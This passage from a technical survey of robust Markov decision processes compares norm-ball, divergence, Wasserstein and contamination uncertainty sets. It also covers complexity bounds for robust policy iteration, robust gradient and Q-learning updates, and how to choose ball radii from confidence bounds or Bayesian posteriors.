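The agent's own rounds are easier to bound. In whichever state the current action falls furthest short of the optimum, the agent must permanently drop that action within about 22 rounds when $\gamma=0.9$. Each state-action pair can be dropped this way only once, so the number of policy changes is at most about 22 times the number of pairs.

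### Sharper bounds from the order of the states

For 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, the first bound is roughly $5\times10^{10}$ rounds per evaluation, before constant factors. Zhong and Ye reduced this bound to 5,715 rounds with a simpler argument that covers L1 balls as well as L∞ balls.

The worst row in either ball depends only on how the states rank by value, so if the adversary's current estimate ranks them correctly, its next row is already exact. The important quantity is therefore the largest true difference in value between two states that the estimate ranks in the wrong order. It is a difference between two entries of one fixed vector, $v^*$. Across all differences between pairs of $S$ numbers, the leading bit can fall in at most $2S-3$ positions, far fewer than for the combinations in the first proof.

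L2 balls don't have this property, because their worst row depends on the values themselves and not only on their ranking. Exact answers can also be irrational. In the running example, all the inputs are whole numbers or simple decimals, but the dispersion is $\sqrt{59}$, which an algorithm that works with fractions can only approximate.

Let $M$ be the total number of state-action pairs. At a fixed discount factor, Zhong and Ye bound the whole cost of robust policy iteration for L1 and L∞ balls by a constant times

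$$(M-S+1)\,(S^4+MS).$$

For weighted L1 balls, taking probability from one successor may use more of the budget than taking it from another, so ranking the states isn't enough to determine the worst row. The bound is still polynomial, but $S^7$ replaces $S^4$ and the second term gains a factor of $\log(2+S)$. These are worst-case guarantees, and neither paper measures running times.

The discount factor has to be fixed because all the bounds grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For example, the 22 rounds in the bound on policy changes increase to 459 at $\gamma=0.99$.

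### A single linear programme

An ordinary MDP is equivalent to one linear programme, whose solution is the smallest state values that satisfy $v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$ for every state and action. The obvious robust version is not linear. Its constraint holds if any row in the ball satisfies the inequality, so the row becomes an unknown too, and the constraint multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values.

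Grand-Clément and Petrik found a convex formulation, but it applies only to a version of the problem with an entropy bonus and needs exponentially large coefficients. They left open whether a tractable exact formulation exists. Zhong and Ye answered this question for separate uncertainty sets that a list of linear inequalities can describe, which include L1 and L∞ balls but not L2 balls.

One linear programme contains a copy of every round that robust policy iteration could need. In each copy, some variables hold the policy's values, others mark the best actions, and others carry the improved policy to the next copy. A single objective keeps the rounds in order by weighting early steps so heavily that no gain in a later step can make up for a loss in an earlier one. The solutions contain the exact robust values and every optimal stationary policy.

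The programme matters because it shows that, at a fixed discount factor, the exact problem has a linear formulation of polynomial size, but it is impractical to solve. With L1 balls, 100 states, 10 actions and $\gamma=0.9$, it has 29,001 copies and more than ten billion variables. Its coefficients include powers of a large whole number with exponents above 100,000. In practice, one would run policy iteration directly.

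Zhong and Ye also show where this approach ends:

- If the discount factor is part of the input, an exact linear programme that one could build and use in polynomial time would also solve parity games in polynomial time. In a parity game, two players move a token around a graph forever, and the largest number that the token visits infinitely often decides the winner by being odd or even. Researchers have long looked for a polynomial algorithm for these games without finding one. The argument uses a reduction by Suilen and Pérez (2026).
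- Under s-rectangularity, a problem with rational data can have an irrational value and a single optimal policy with irrational probabilities, like the $\sqrt3-1$ in Grand-Clément's example. The solution of a linear programme with rational coefficients can't represent such a policy directly.
- A strongly polynomial algorithm for every set that linear inequalities describe would do the same for linear programming itself, which is a famous open problem. One state and one action are enough for this, since the uncertain reward can encode any linear programme. L1 and L∞ balls escape because of their special shape.

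### Following the gradient

All these methods need the full nominal model and a table of state values. Policy gradient methods can instead learn from simulated runs. In the non-robust case, the derivative of the expected return with respect to $\pi(a\mid s)$ is $d(s)\,Q(s,a)$, where $d(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there and following the policy afterwards.

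The robust gradient has the same form, but both factors are computed under the worst model. The agent can't count visits under that model, because its simulator follows the nominal one. The policy gradient method of Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) instead corrects the nominal counts, using the Sherman–Morrison formula for the rank-one worst model. In that formula, the vector $y^\top=k^\top D_0$ shows which states gain and lose visits. For an L1 ball, $k$ is $+1/2$ at the best state, $-1/2$ at the worst state and zero elsewhere, so $y$ is half the difference between the visits in runs started from the best state and those started from the worst. An agent that can restart its simulator in either state could estimate $y$ without simulating the worst model.

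In the two-state example, the correction moves visits from the good state to the bad one, so the gradient gives more weight to decisions in the bad state.

According to Kumar, Derman and colleagues, the robust gradient has the same time complexity as the ordinary one. But its correction relies on the same assumptions as the penalty form, so it can fail when probabilities reach zero. Ho and colleagues cite two gradient methods for exact uncertainty sets, by Wang and coauthors (2023) and Li and coauthors (2025), and note that both require more computation.

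### Q-learning with an estimated dispersion

Q-learning needs neither a model nor a gradient. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every pair and adjusts it after each observed transition. With separate balls and known rewards, the robust version with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r(s,a)-\gamma\beta_{sa}\,\hat\kappa_q(v)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $v(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$ and $\hat\kappa_q$ is an estimate of the dispersion. Kumar and colleagues suggest tracking the highest and lowest values for L1 balls, and estimating the mean and the second moment for L2 balls. (One version of this recursion in their paper lacks the $\gamma$ before the next-state term.)

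The L2 dispersion counts every state once, but an agent visits some states far more often than others, so a mean over visited states is biased unless the agent reweights it. For L1, a running maximum never comes down by itself, so one early overestimate could inflate the penalty for the rest of training. An agent that stores its values in a table can avoid both problems by occasionally recomputing the dispersion from the table.

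For shared balls, Kumar and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns the action values quickly and the state values more slowly, and follows the current threshold policy. Under that policy, the agent might never retry an action that looks bad early on, so in practice it would need extra exploration. They leave the proof of convergence to future work and report no learning experiments.

### Large and continuous state spaces

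When there are too many states for a table, the agent has to approximate the values with a function such as a neural network. It still estimates the averages over next states from samples, but the dispersion depends on the values of all states. For L1, the dispersion is calculated from the highest and lowest of these values, and a sample of states will usually miss both, which makes the penalty too small.

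The L2 radius needed to describe a given uncertainty depends on how finely we divide the state space. Suppose we split every state into four identical copies. The L2 dispersion doubles, because the sum of squares has four times as many terms. Spreading the same shift in probability over the copies halves its L2 norm. The radius must therefore halve to describe the same uncertainty, and it goes to zero as the grid becomes finer. The L1 radius stays the same, because the total probability that moves doesn't depend on the grid.

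*Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by changing the uncertainty set. Suppose the value of a state is a weighted sum of features such as a robot's position and speed, $v(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$. The set can then bound the change in the expected features of the next state instead of the change in every probability. If this change has Euclidean norm at most $\delta$, the expected value falls by at most $\delta\|w\|_2$. A constant feature has the same expectation under every model, so its weight can be left out of the norm, just as adding a constant to all the values leaves the dispersion unchanged.

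The penalty now depends only on the weights, so the agent can compute it without looking at any states. Zhou and colleagues proved that their method converges to the optimal robust policy, up to the function approximation error, and tested it on simulated robots and a real wheeled robot. But their set is no longer a norm ball around the transition probabilities. It guards only against changes that show up in the chosen features, so the choice of features partly determines the uncertainty set.

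## Which norm should define the ball?

L1, L2 and L∞ balls all have fast updates, so computing time is rarely a reason to choose one over another. The more important difference is which errors of the nominal model each ball covers.

### What each ball limits

An L1 ball of radius $\beta$ covers any error that misplaces at most $\beta/2$ of the probability. Some papers use the misplaced probability, known as the total variation distance, as the radius, so comparing radii across papers may require converting by a factor of two. An L∞ ball covers any row whose entries are all within $\beta$ of their nominal values. Asadi and colleagues favour it partly because estimation from samples naturally gives an error bound for each entry. An L2 ball limits the sum of the squared errors, so it allows a few large errors or many small ones.

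Suppose two nominal rows, each over 100 successors, both have 0.05 of the probability in the wrong place. In the first row, one successor has 0.05 too much and another has 0.05 too little. In the second, 50 successors each have 0.001 too much and the other 50 each have 0.001 too little.

| Error | L1 norm | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on two successors | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.05 |
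| Spread over 100 successors | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The L1 norm is the same for both rows, while the L∞ norm is fifty times larger for the concentrated error. An L∞ ball therefore suits a model with many small errors and no large ones.

At equal radius, the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the L∞ ball, and the gaps between them grow with the number of successors. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the norm and the number of successors. For example, if 100 successors are equally likely and $\beta=0.01$, the adversary can move up to 0.5% of the probability with the L1 ball, 5% with the L2 ball and 50% with the L∞ ball.

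### How the penalty grows with the number of successors

The dispersion of the values shows the same effect. Suppose the successors' values are evenly spaced from 0 to 10:

| Successors | L1 ball | L2 ball | L∞ ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 7.5 | 13 |
| 100 | 5 | 29 | 253 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 91 | 2,503 |

The L1 dispersion is half the range, so extra successors don't change it. The L2 dispersion grows roughly with the square root of the number of successors, and the L∞ dispersion grows in proportion to the number itself. The exact loss can't exceed 10, because the adversary runs out of probability to move. The growth depends on the values being spread out. If all successors but one have the same value and the range is still 10, the dispersion is 5 for L1, about 10 for L2 and 10 for L∞, however many successors there are.

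The three balls need different radii to cover the same data, so L1 isn't necessarily the least cautious choice in practice. The L1 radius must grow with the number of successors, while the L∞ radius hardly grows. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, therefore expect L∞ to do better when the value function is sparse, meaning only a few states differ in value from the rest.

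Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, turn this into a rule of thumb. With $\bar v$ the mean of the values, $\tilde v$ their median and $S$ the number of states, they prefer L1 when

$$\sum_s|v(s)-\bar v|\;>\;\sqrt S\,\max_s|v(s)-\tilde v| .$$

For the values $(1,2,3,4,5)$, the two sides are 6 and 4.5, which favours L1. For $(0,0,0,0,-5)$, they are 8 and 11.2, which favours L∞. Russel and colleagues tried both sets of values in a single Bellman update and also found that L∞ could do better with the second, sparse set. The rule comes from general-purpose confidence bounds, so it needn't hold when the radius comes from a Bayesian posterior.

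### Weighted norms

Unweighted norms treat equal errors in any two successors' probabilities the same. But these errors affect the agent differently, because the adversary harms it by shifting probability to low-value states. A weighted L1 ball accounts for this by requiring $\sum_i w_i|u_i|\le\beta$, where $u_i$ is the error in successor $i$'s probability. A larger weight $w_i$ makes the ball narrower in direction $i$.

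Behzadian and colleagues give an example with three outcomes worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is Dirichlet with parameters $(10,10,1)$, so the estimated probabilities are about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05. Most of the uncertainty is about how the probability divides between the two good outcomes, which doesn't affect the return. An unweighted ball has to be wide enough to cover this uncertainty, which lets the adversary make the bad outcome more likely. Weighting the norm in proportion to $(0.25,0.25,1)$ prevents this.

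At 80% confidence, the reported guarantee rises from −0.06 to 0.16, although the two balls have about the same volume. The 0.16 figure must be slightly too high, because no valid guarantee can exceed the 20th percentile of the return under this posterior, which is 0.153, but the direction of the effect is still right. The guarantee depends on the ball's span, the difference between the highest and lowest expected values it contains. Behzadian and colleagues prove that the guarantee falls short of the best possible one by at most the largest span of any row's ball, divided by $1-\gamma$.

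To choose weights automatically, Russel and colleagues minimise the penalty. For a weighted L1 ball, it is at most

$$\beta\,\max_i\frac{|v_i-\omega|}{w_i}$$

for any constant $\omega$. They fix $\omega$ in advance and require the squared weights to sum to one, since otherwise they could shrink the ball at will by scaling all the weights up. The best weights make all the ratios equal, so $w_i$ is proportional to $|v_i-\omega|$. For L∞, the maximum becomes a sum and the best $w_i$ is proportional to $|v_i-\omega|^{1/3}$.

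In the running example, with values $(10,8,4,0)$ and $\omega$ at the midpoint 5, the L1 weights are about $(0.65,0.39,0.13,0.65)$, and they reduce the penalty from $10\beta$ with equal weights to $7.7\beta$. For L∞, with $\omega$ at the median, the penalty drops only from $28\beta$ to $27\beta$.

The weights depend on distance from a central value, so the best and worst successors get the same weight, and the ball narrows for very good states as well as very bad ones. The choice of centre also matters. In the three-outcome example, the midpoint is equally far from all the values, so using it would give equal weights and no improvement. The weights that Behzadian and colleagues use there correspond to $\omega=0$.

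Changing the weights can leave the true row outside the ball, so the radius has to be recomputed afterwards. The full procedure solves the nominal problem for a rough set of values, computes the weights for each state-action pair, and then finds the smallest radius that restores the required confidence. The method is valid only with this last step, because a ball that is narrower in the harmful directions has to be wider in others. If the radius is instead based on a judgement about how the real environment might differ from a simulator, there are no data for recomputing it, and the same weights would rule out the most harmful errors by assumption.

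### Do the weights help?

Russel and colleagues simulated datasets with 100 observed transitions per state-action pair and compared the returns that each ball could guarantee. They obtained radii in two ways. The Bayesian method started from a uniform prior over the reachable next states and drew 10,000 samples from the posterior. The other method used Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no prior. These are some of the guarantees at the 95% confidence level:

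| Problem | Bayesian L1: plain | Weighted | Hoeffding L1: plain | Weighted | Hoeffding L∞: plain | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 2,278 | 21,591 | 490 | 655 | 490 | 7,156 |
| Population control | −107,348 | −7,552 | −110,656 | −89,607 | −133,427 | −42,236 |
| Inventory | 295 | 419 | 184 | 233 | 124 | 242 |
| Cart-pole | 23.9 | 26.4 | 3.5 | 24.7 | 22.9 | 26.0 |

Weighting raises every guarantee in the table. In all four problems, weighted L1 gives the best guarantee with Bayesian radii, and weighted L∞ gives the best with Hoeffding radii. The two unweighted Hoeffding balls give the same guarantee in RiverSwim, where an agent swims against a current, probably because they are so wide that they don't constrain the adversary.

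In their follow-up, Behzadian and colleagues measured the gap between the guaranteed and nominal returns on five problems. Weighting reduced this gap by a geometric mean factor of 2.8 with Bayesian radii and 1.6 with radii that need no prior. With Bayesian L1 balls, the gap fell from 77% to 12% of the nominal return for cart-pole, but only from 97% to 90% for inventory management.

There are reasons to discount these numbers a little. The procedure in the follow-up forbids impossible transitions by giving them infinite weight. The paper describes this as part of the weight optimisation, so the plain balls may have lacked it, and some of the gain may come from forbidding transitions rather than from the weights as such. The prior-free guarantees also require weights that don't depend on the data used for the radius, but the experiments used the same dataset for the weights and the radius.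 A higher guarantee also doesn't necessarily mean a higher return in the true environment, though it does give a user more reason to trust the policy.

### Chi-squared, KL and other divergences

Chi-squared sets, one of the main alternatives to norm balls, can be written as balls in a weighted L2 norm. The chi-squared distance divides each squared error by the nominal probability, which corresponds to L2 weights of $1/\sqrt{P_0}$. Ho and colleagues use this to solve problems with chi-squared sets by their L2 method. Clavier and colleagues exclude chi-squared from their general norms, but they use one fixed weight vector, while the chi-squared weights change with every nominal row.

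If the worst row has no negative entries, a chi-squared ball with $\sum_i u_i^2/P_0(i)\le\rho$ lowers the expected value by $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the next state's value under the nominal row. In the running example this standard deviation is 3.25, so $\rho=0.04$ lowers the expected value by 0.65. Unlike the dispersion $\kappa_q$, the standard deviation gives little weight to rare successors. This suits sampling error, since the variance of an estimated small probability is roughly proportional to the probability. The ball is less suitable for guarding against a disaster that is rare under the nominal model but not in reality. For example, if a successor worth 0 has nominal probability 0.001 and every other successor is worth 10, the adversary can raise that probability only to about 0.007 at $\rho=0.04$.

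Chi-squared is one of the φ-divergences, which measure distance by

$$\sum_i P_0(i)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{p(i)}{P_0(i)}\right)$$

for a convex function $\phi$ that is zero at 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has $\phi(t)=t\log t-t+1$. The L1 distance belongs to the family too, with $\phi(t)=|t-1|$.

Love and Bayraksan's *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs* classifies these divergences by whether they can "pop" an outcome, giving positive probability to something the nominal model rules out, and whether they can "suppress" one, reducing a positive probability to zero. L1 can do both, while KL and the chi-squared distance used in robust reinforcement learning can only suppress. With these two, the adversary never uses a transition that the nominal model excludes.

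The main attraction of KL is that it rules out transitions that have zero probability under the nominal model. *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022) recommends a KL-type distance when one is confident about which transitions are possible. In a grid world, a KL ball stops the adversary from sending the robot across the map, without requiring a list of permitted successor states. But if a possible transition is merely missing from the data, the agent will not consider it, however large the KL radius is.

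When outcomes come from high-quality data, Love and Bayraksan also suggest avoiding divergences that can suppress them. They suggest allowing suppression when the data are poorly sampled or come from opinion. The same name can refer to divergences that behave differently. Some authors write "KL" for the divergence with its arguments reversed, which can pop but not suppress. The same is true of the distance that statisticians usually call chi-squared, which has $p$ in the denominator instead of $P_0$.

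### Distance between states

Lp norms and φ-divergences don't depend on how far apart two states are. An error in the probability that a robot slips into the next cell counts as much as an error in the probability that it jumps across the grid, if the probabilities change by the same amounts. A Wasserstein distance instead weights the probability moved by the distance it travels. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP* (2020) gives this as its reason for using Wasserstein balls.

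In the earlier grid example, an L1 radius of 0.1 let the adversary move 0.05 of the probability to a distant pit, for a loss of 3.6. If the pit is at least 20 cells from any of the robot's next cells, a Wasserstein budget of 0.1 cells lets the adversary move at most 0.005 of the probability there, for a loss of at most 0.36. The same budget still covers a 5% chance of landing two cells off target.

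Wasserstein balls have the greatest advantage in continuous spaces. A nominal row built from samples puts all its probability on finitely many points, and a KL ball around it contains only reweightings of those points. An L1 ball around it can't contain a continuous true distribution unless it contains every distribution, because any continuous distribution is at the maximum total variation distance, 1, from a distribution on finitely many points. A Wasserstein ball can contain the true distribution at a moderate radius.

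A Wasserstein ball requires the user to choose a sensible distance between states. States that look close can have different consequences, such as two cells on either side of a cliff edge, or two similar inventory levels of which only one triggers a penalty. Each update must also compute how much probability moves between each pair of states, which can require $S^2$ extra variables per row.

Weighted norms can partly reproduce a Wasserstein ball. If the nominal row puts all its probability on one cell, a Wasserstein ball is exactly a weighted L1 ball in which each cell's weight is its distance from that cell. For a more spread-out row, the match is only approximate, because each successor has one weight, which can't depend on where the probability came from.

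### Contamination

An R-contamination set assumes that the nominal model is right with probability $1-R$ at each step and that anything at all may happen otherwise. The worst-case expected value, as *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives it, is

$$(1-R)\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+R\min_{s'}v(s').$$

With $R=0.05$, contamination causes a loss of $0.05\times7.2=0.36$ in the running example. An L1 adversary that moves the same 0.05 of probability causes a loss of 0.50, because it can take the full 0.05 from the best successor, while contamination takes a proportional share from each.

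The formula is exact for any radius and, like the penalty form, suits model-free learning. But if $R$ is the same for every state and action, so is the second term, and it can't affect which action is best. The robust policy is then the optimal policy of the nominal MDP with a smaller discount factor, $\gamma(1-R)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.05$, the discount factor becomes 0.94, and the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ shrinks from 100 steps to 17.

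### The case for norms

The usual argument for norms is computational. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, notes that norm sets are a common choice for large problems because they lead to simple convex programs. This argument has weakened, since Ho and colleagues now have fast approximate updates for KL sets, and Zhong and Ye show that Wasserstein balls, like L1 and L∞ balls, have linear descriptions and strongly polynomial algorithms at a fixed discount factor. Norms still have the advantage of the penalty form, with one dispersion for all state-action pairs, but only where that form is accurate.

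Another argument for norm balls is that their radius is easy to set and explain. An L1 radius of 0.1 means that at most 5% of the transition probability can move to other next states. A KL radius of 0.01 can't be read as directly, though Pinsker's inequality limits the probability moved to about 7%. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* that equal radii for different distances need not describe comparable changes. The advantage mostly disappears when the radius is fitted to data, because smooth φ-divergences have a standard large-sample formula for it.

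Restricting the ball to the possible successors, where they are known, removes the main advantage of KL. The objection that norms ignore the distance between states is harder to answer, and for continuous or map-like state spaces it is a good reason to choose a Wasserstein ball. In a finite model without a natural distance, a norm ball is a reasonable default, and the likely kind of error can decide which one:

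| Likely error in the nominal model | Suitable ball |
|---|---|
| A limited share of transitions goes somewhere unexpected | L1, with a radius of twice that share |
| Each probability has its own margin of error | L∞, weighted if the margins differ |
| Many errors of mixed size, with a limit on their total square | L2 |
| Sampling error, with all possible successors observed | L2 with weights $1/\sqrt{P_0}$ (chi-squared) |
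| Sampling error mostly among successors of similar value | Weighted L1 or L∞, with the radius recomputed |

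## How large should the ball be?

A larger radius gives the adversary more options, which always lowers the guaranteed value. It doesn't always make the agent more cautious, because the agent may still act the same way.

### One radius everywhere

Recall that sa-rectangular balls with the same radius $\beta$ for every state-action pair leave the nominal policy optimal if the penalty form is exact. They do lower the values, and the penalty form gives the amount. Let $v_0$ be the optimal values under the nominal model. Subtracting a constant $c$ from every state value lowers the expected next-state value by $c$ and leaves the dispersion unchanged, so the robust update of $v_0-c\mathbf 1$ is

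$$\max_a\Big[R_0(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,v_0(s')\Big]-\gamma c-\gamma\beta\kappa_q(v_0)=v_0(s)-\gamma c-\gamma\beta\kappa_q(v_0).$$

This equals $v_0(s)-c$ exactly when

$$c=\frac{\gamma\,\beta\,\kappa_q(v_0)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The optimal robust values are therefore the nominal ones minus $c$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=0.1$, an L1 ball and a value range of 10, the value of every state falls by 4.5. This follows from the update formula of Kumar and colleagues.

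With equal radii, the policy doesn't change, even though a policy can reduce its penalty by making the states more equal in value. In the L1 case, the whole ball is valid only if every nominal probability is at least $\beta/2$, so at every step the agent has at least that chance of moving to any given state. A policy that gives up value in the good states to narrow the range therefore loses value in all the other states too, and this loss is at least as large as the reduction in penalty.

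A uniform contamination set, which is not a norm ball, only shortens the effective horizon. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) takes this as a sign that the set has limited applicability. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) instead takes it as evidence that a shorter effective horizon makes a policy more robust, but adds that one should still test the policy with the original discount factor. A uniform norm ball in penalty form doesn't even shorten the horizon.

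The radius starts to affect the agent's behaviour when it differs between actions. Suppose one action has a radius of 0.4 and another 0.1, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a dispersion of 5. Their penalties differ by $0.9\times5\times0.3=1.35$, so the agent takes the less certain action only if its nominal value is at least 1.35 higher. If all actions have the same radius and changing it changes the agent's behaviour, the cause is clipped probabilities, forbidden transitions, shared budgets or an approximation error.

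### The largest radius

Two distributions can differ by at most 2 in the L1 norm, so an L1 ball of radius 2 contains every distribution. (The corresponding limits are $\sqrt2$ for L2 and 1 for L∞.) The adversary can then send the agent to the worst state in the model whatever it does, and the exact update becomes

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a R_0(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'}v(s').$$

The second term is the same for all actions, so the agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. A robot next to a cliff has no reason to step back, because under the worst-case model every move is equally likely to end at the bottom. An excessive radius thus makes the agent short-sighted instead of careful. If the ball includes only physically possible successors, the agent still plans, but as if the worst possible outcome of each action were certain.

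### Where caution starts to cost

A choice between two actions illustrates what happens between these extremes. A bold action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. A safe action leads to states worth 8 and 7 with equal probability. The nominal values are 9 and 7.5. If an L1 adversary can only move probability between each action's two successors, it lowers the bold action's value by $5\beta$ and the safe action's by $0.5\beta$, so the agent switches to the safe action at $\beta=1/3$.

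| Radius used for planning | Action | No change | 5% of probability moves to the worse state | 20% moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Bold | 9.0 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Above 1/3 | Safe | 7.5 | 7.45 | 7.3 |

Every radius above 1/3 gives the same returns because the policy has already switched to the safe action. Too small a radius lowers the return by 0.3 if the large change happens, while too large a radius lowers it by 1.5 if nothing changes. If these were the only two possibilities, the large change would need a probability of at least 83% for the safe action to be better on average. The robust objective doesn't use that probability, so the user can only account for it through the choice of radius.

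### Radii from a confidence level

When the nominal model comes from data, statistics can supply the radius. Suppose the agent has observed $n$ independent transitions from a state-action pair with $S$ possible successors, and let $\hat p$ be the observed frequencies. Weissman and coauthors proved in 2003 that the true row $p$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\|\hat p-p\|_1\ge\beta\big)\le(2^S-2)\,e^{-n\beta^2/2}.$$

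The factor $2^S-2$ counts the sets of successors whose total probability could be wrong. To cover all $M$ state-action pairs at once with probability $1-\delta$, each pair may fail with probability at most $\delta/M$, which gives

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{M(2^S-2)}{\delta}} .$$

For L∞, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of one entry, $\Pr(|\hat p_i-p_i|\ge\beta)\le2e^{-2n\beta^2}$. Covering all $SM$ entries requires

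$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SM}{\delta}} .$$

Behzadian and colleagues extend this bound to weighted L∞ balls. (Their printed condition has its inequality sign the wrong way round. The radius to use is the one that makes the two sides equal.)

With 12 state-action pairs and 95% joint confidence, the radii are:

| | 4 successors, 100 samples per pair | 4 successors, 10,000 samples | 100 successors, 100 samples |
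|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| L∞ | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

In the running example, the nominal row $(0.4,0.3,0.2,0.1)$ and next-state values $(10,8,4,0)$ give an expected value of 7.2. The radii in the first column lower this by 2.0 for L1 and 2.7 for L∞ in one step. If every state-action pair has the L1 radius of 0.40 and the penalty form holds, the total discounted loss at $\gamma=0.9$ is 18, almost twice the difference in value between the best and worst states.

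The confidence level has little effect on the radius because it appears inside a logarithm. Raising it from 95% to 99% increases the L1 radius from 0.40 to 0.44, and lowering it to 50% reduces the radius only to 0.34. A lower confidence level will therefore do little to make an overly cautious policy less cautious. The number of samples matters much more, since four times as many samples halve the radius.

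### Why these radii are too cautious

Petrik and Russell (2019) argue in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that confidence regions guarantee more than a planner needs. A region that contains the true row protects against every vector of state values, for every policy, but the planner ends up with only one of each. For that vector $v$, the ball only needs to contain some row whose expected value is no higher than the true row's, so the true row can lie outside the ball.

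To show how much the first kind of excess enlarges the ball, the paper assumes that the order of the states by value is known in advance. The factor $2^S$ in its version of the L1 bound then becomes $S$. The radius falls only from 0.41 to 0.37 with 4 successors, but from 1.22 to 0.45 with 100.

Similarly, in the running example, the next state's value has a standard deviation of 3.25 under the nominal row, so its average over 100 samples has a standard error of 0.325. By the normal approximation, a one-sided bound that may fail with probability $0.05/12$ lies 2.64 standard errors below the estimate. A loss of about 0.86 would therefore be enough if the state values were known beforehand, whereas the L1 ball produces a loss of 2.0. An L1 radius of 0.17 would reduce the loss to about 0.86.

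A bound for a fixed vector doesn't cover the state values that the planner computes. They come from the same data as the nominal row, so errors in the row can influence them.

### Bayesian radii

The Bayesian approach avoids the difficulty by treating the data as fixed and the true model as random. It updates a prior over transition models with the observed transitions to obtain a posterior. Given the data, the computed state values are a fixed vector.

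The aim is usually the percentile criterion, which looks for the policy with the highest guarantee $y$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr\big(\text{return of }\pi\text{ under the random model}\ge y\big)\ge1-\delta .$$

The percentile criterion maximises the return that a policy achieves with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random model. A common choice is $\delta=0.05$, while $\delta=0.5$ maximises the median return. Delage and Mannor (2010) showed that solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so robust MDPs are used to approximate it. If the uncertainty set contains the random model with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust return is a valid guarantee at that confidence level, though usually not the highest one.

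A Bayesian credible region is the simplest such set. Behzadian and colleagues compute its radius for each state-action pair as follows:

1. Draw many rows from the posterior and take their mean as the nominal row.
2. Measure the distance from each drawn row to the mean.
3. Sort the distances and take the one below which a share $1-\delta/M$ of them lies.

With 12 state-action pairs, 95% confidence and 10,000 draws, the radius is the 9,959th smallest distance. Only 41 draws lie beyond it, so the radius is somewhat noisy. With 1,000 pairs, the ball must contain 99.995% of the draws, and one would need 20,000 draws to expect even one outside it. Behzadian and colleagues therefore call the method impractical for large numbers of states and actions.

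For the running example with 100 observations and a uniform prior, a normal approximation gives the credible region an L1 radius of about 0.3. The loss is then about 1.5, compared with 2.0 for the distribution-free ball and 0.86 for a known vector of values.

To get closer to the lower figure, Petrik and Russell fit the sets to the values that the planner computes. Their method, RSVF, keeps a list of value vectors, starting with a guess. For each vector $v$ and each state-action pair, it uses the posterior to find a level that the true expected value exceeds with probability $1-\delta/M$. It then chooses the centre and radius of the smallest ball that contains, for every vector on the list, some row whose expected value is at or below that vector's level. After solving the robust problem, the algorithm checks whether the guarantee also holds for the new value vector. If it does, the algorithm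 stops. Otherwise, it adds the vector to the list and repeats.

If the list has only one vector, the ball can shrink to a single pessimistic row, so its radius no longer measures uncertainty about the model. The algorithm may also fail to stop. If that happens, Petrik and Russell suggest using ordinary credible regions for the pairs that still fail the check.

One test used a single update with five successor states worth 1 to 5, and 200 simulated datasets for each sample size. A 95% guarantee may fail 5% of the time, and the guarantees from RSVF failed at about that rate. Those from confidence regions and credible regions never failed, so they were lower than necessary. On two complete MDPs, RiverSwim and a population control problem, RSVF never failed either, so it was also overly cautious there. In RiverSwim, the credible regions were only slightly better than the distribution-free ones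 because the uniform prior contained little information.

The five problems on which Behzadian and colleagues tested weighted balls also show the effect of a Bayesian radius. The figures are the gap between the nominal and the guaranteed return, as a percentage of the nominal return, so anything above 100% means a negative guarantee:

| Problem | Plain L1, no prior | Plain L1, Bayesian | Weighted L1, no prior | Weighted L1, Bayesian |
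|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 80 | 60 | 53 | 25 |
| Machine replacement | 583 | 156 | 105 | 41 |
| Population growth | 566 | 524 | 555 | 184 |
| Inventory | 105 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| Cart-pole | 78 | 77 | 77 | 12 |

With unweighted balls, the Bayesian radius helps greatly in machine replacement and hardly at all in cart-pole. It helps much more when combined with weights. A smaller ball of the wrong shape still lets the adversary move in the most harmful directions.

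Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable, since even the best policy can't guarantee its nominal return with 95% confidence. But *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that credible regions can be suboptimal for the percentile criterion even with an optimised shape.

### Error that more data cannot remove

All of these radii shrink to zero as data accumulate, which is right if the only problem is estimation error. They offer no protection if the environment changes after the agent has collected its data, or if a simulator produced the data and the real system works differently.

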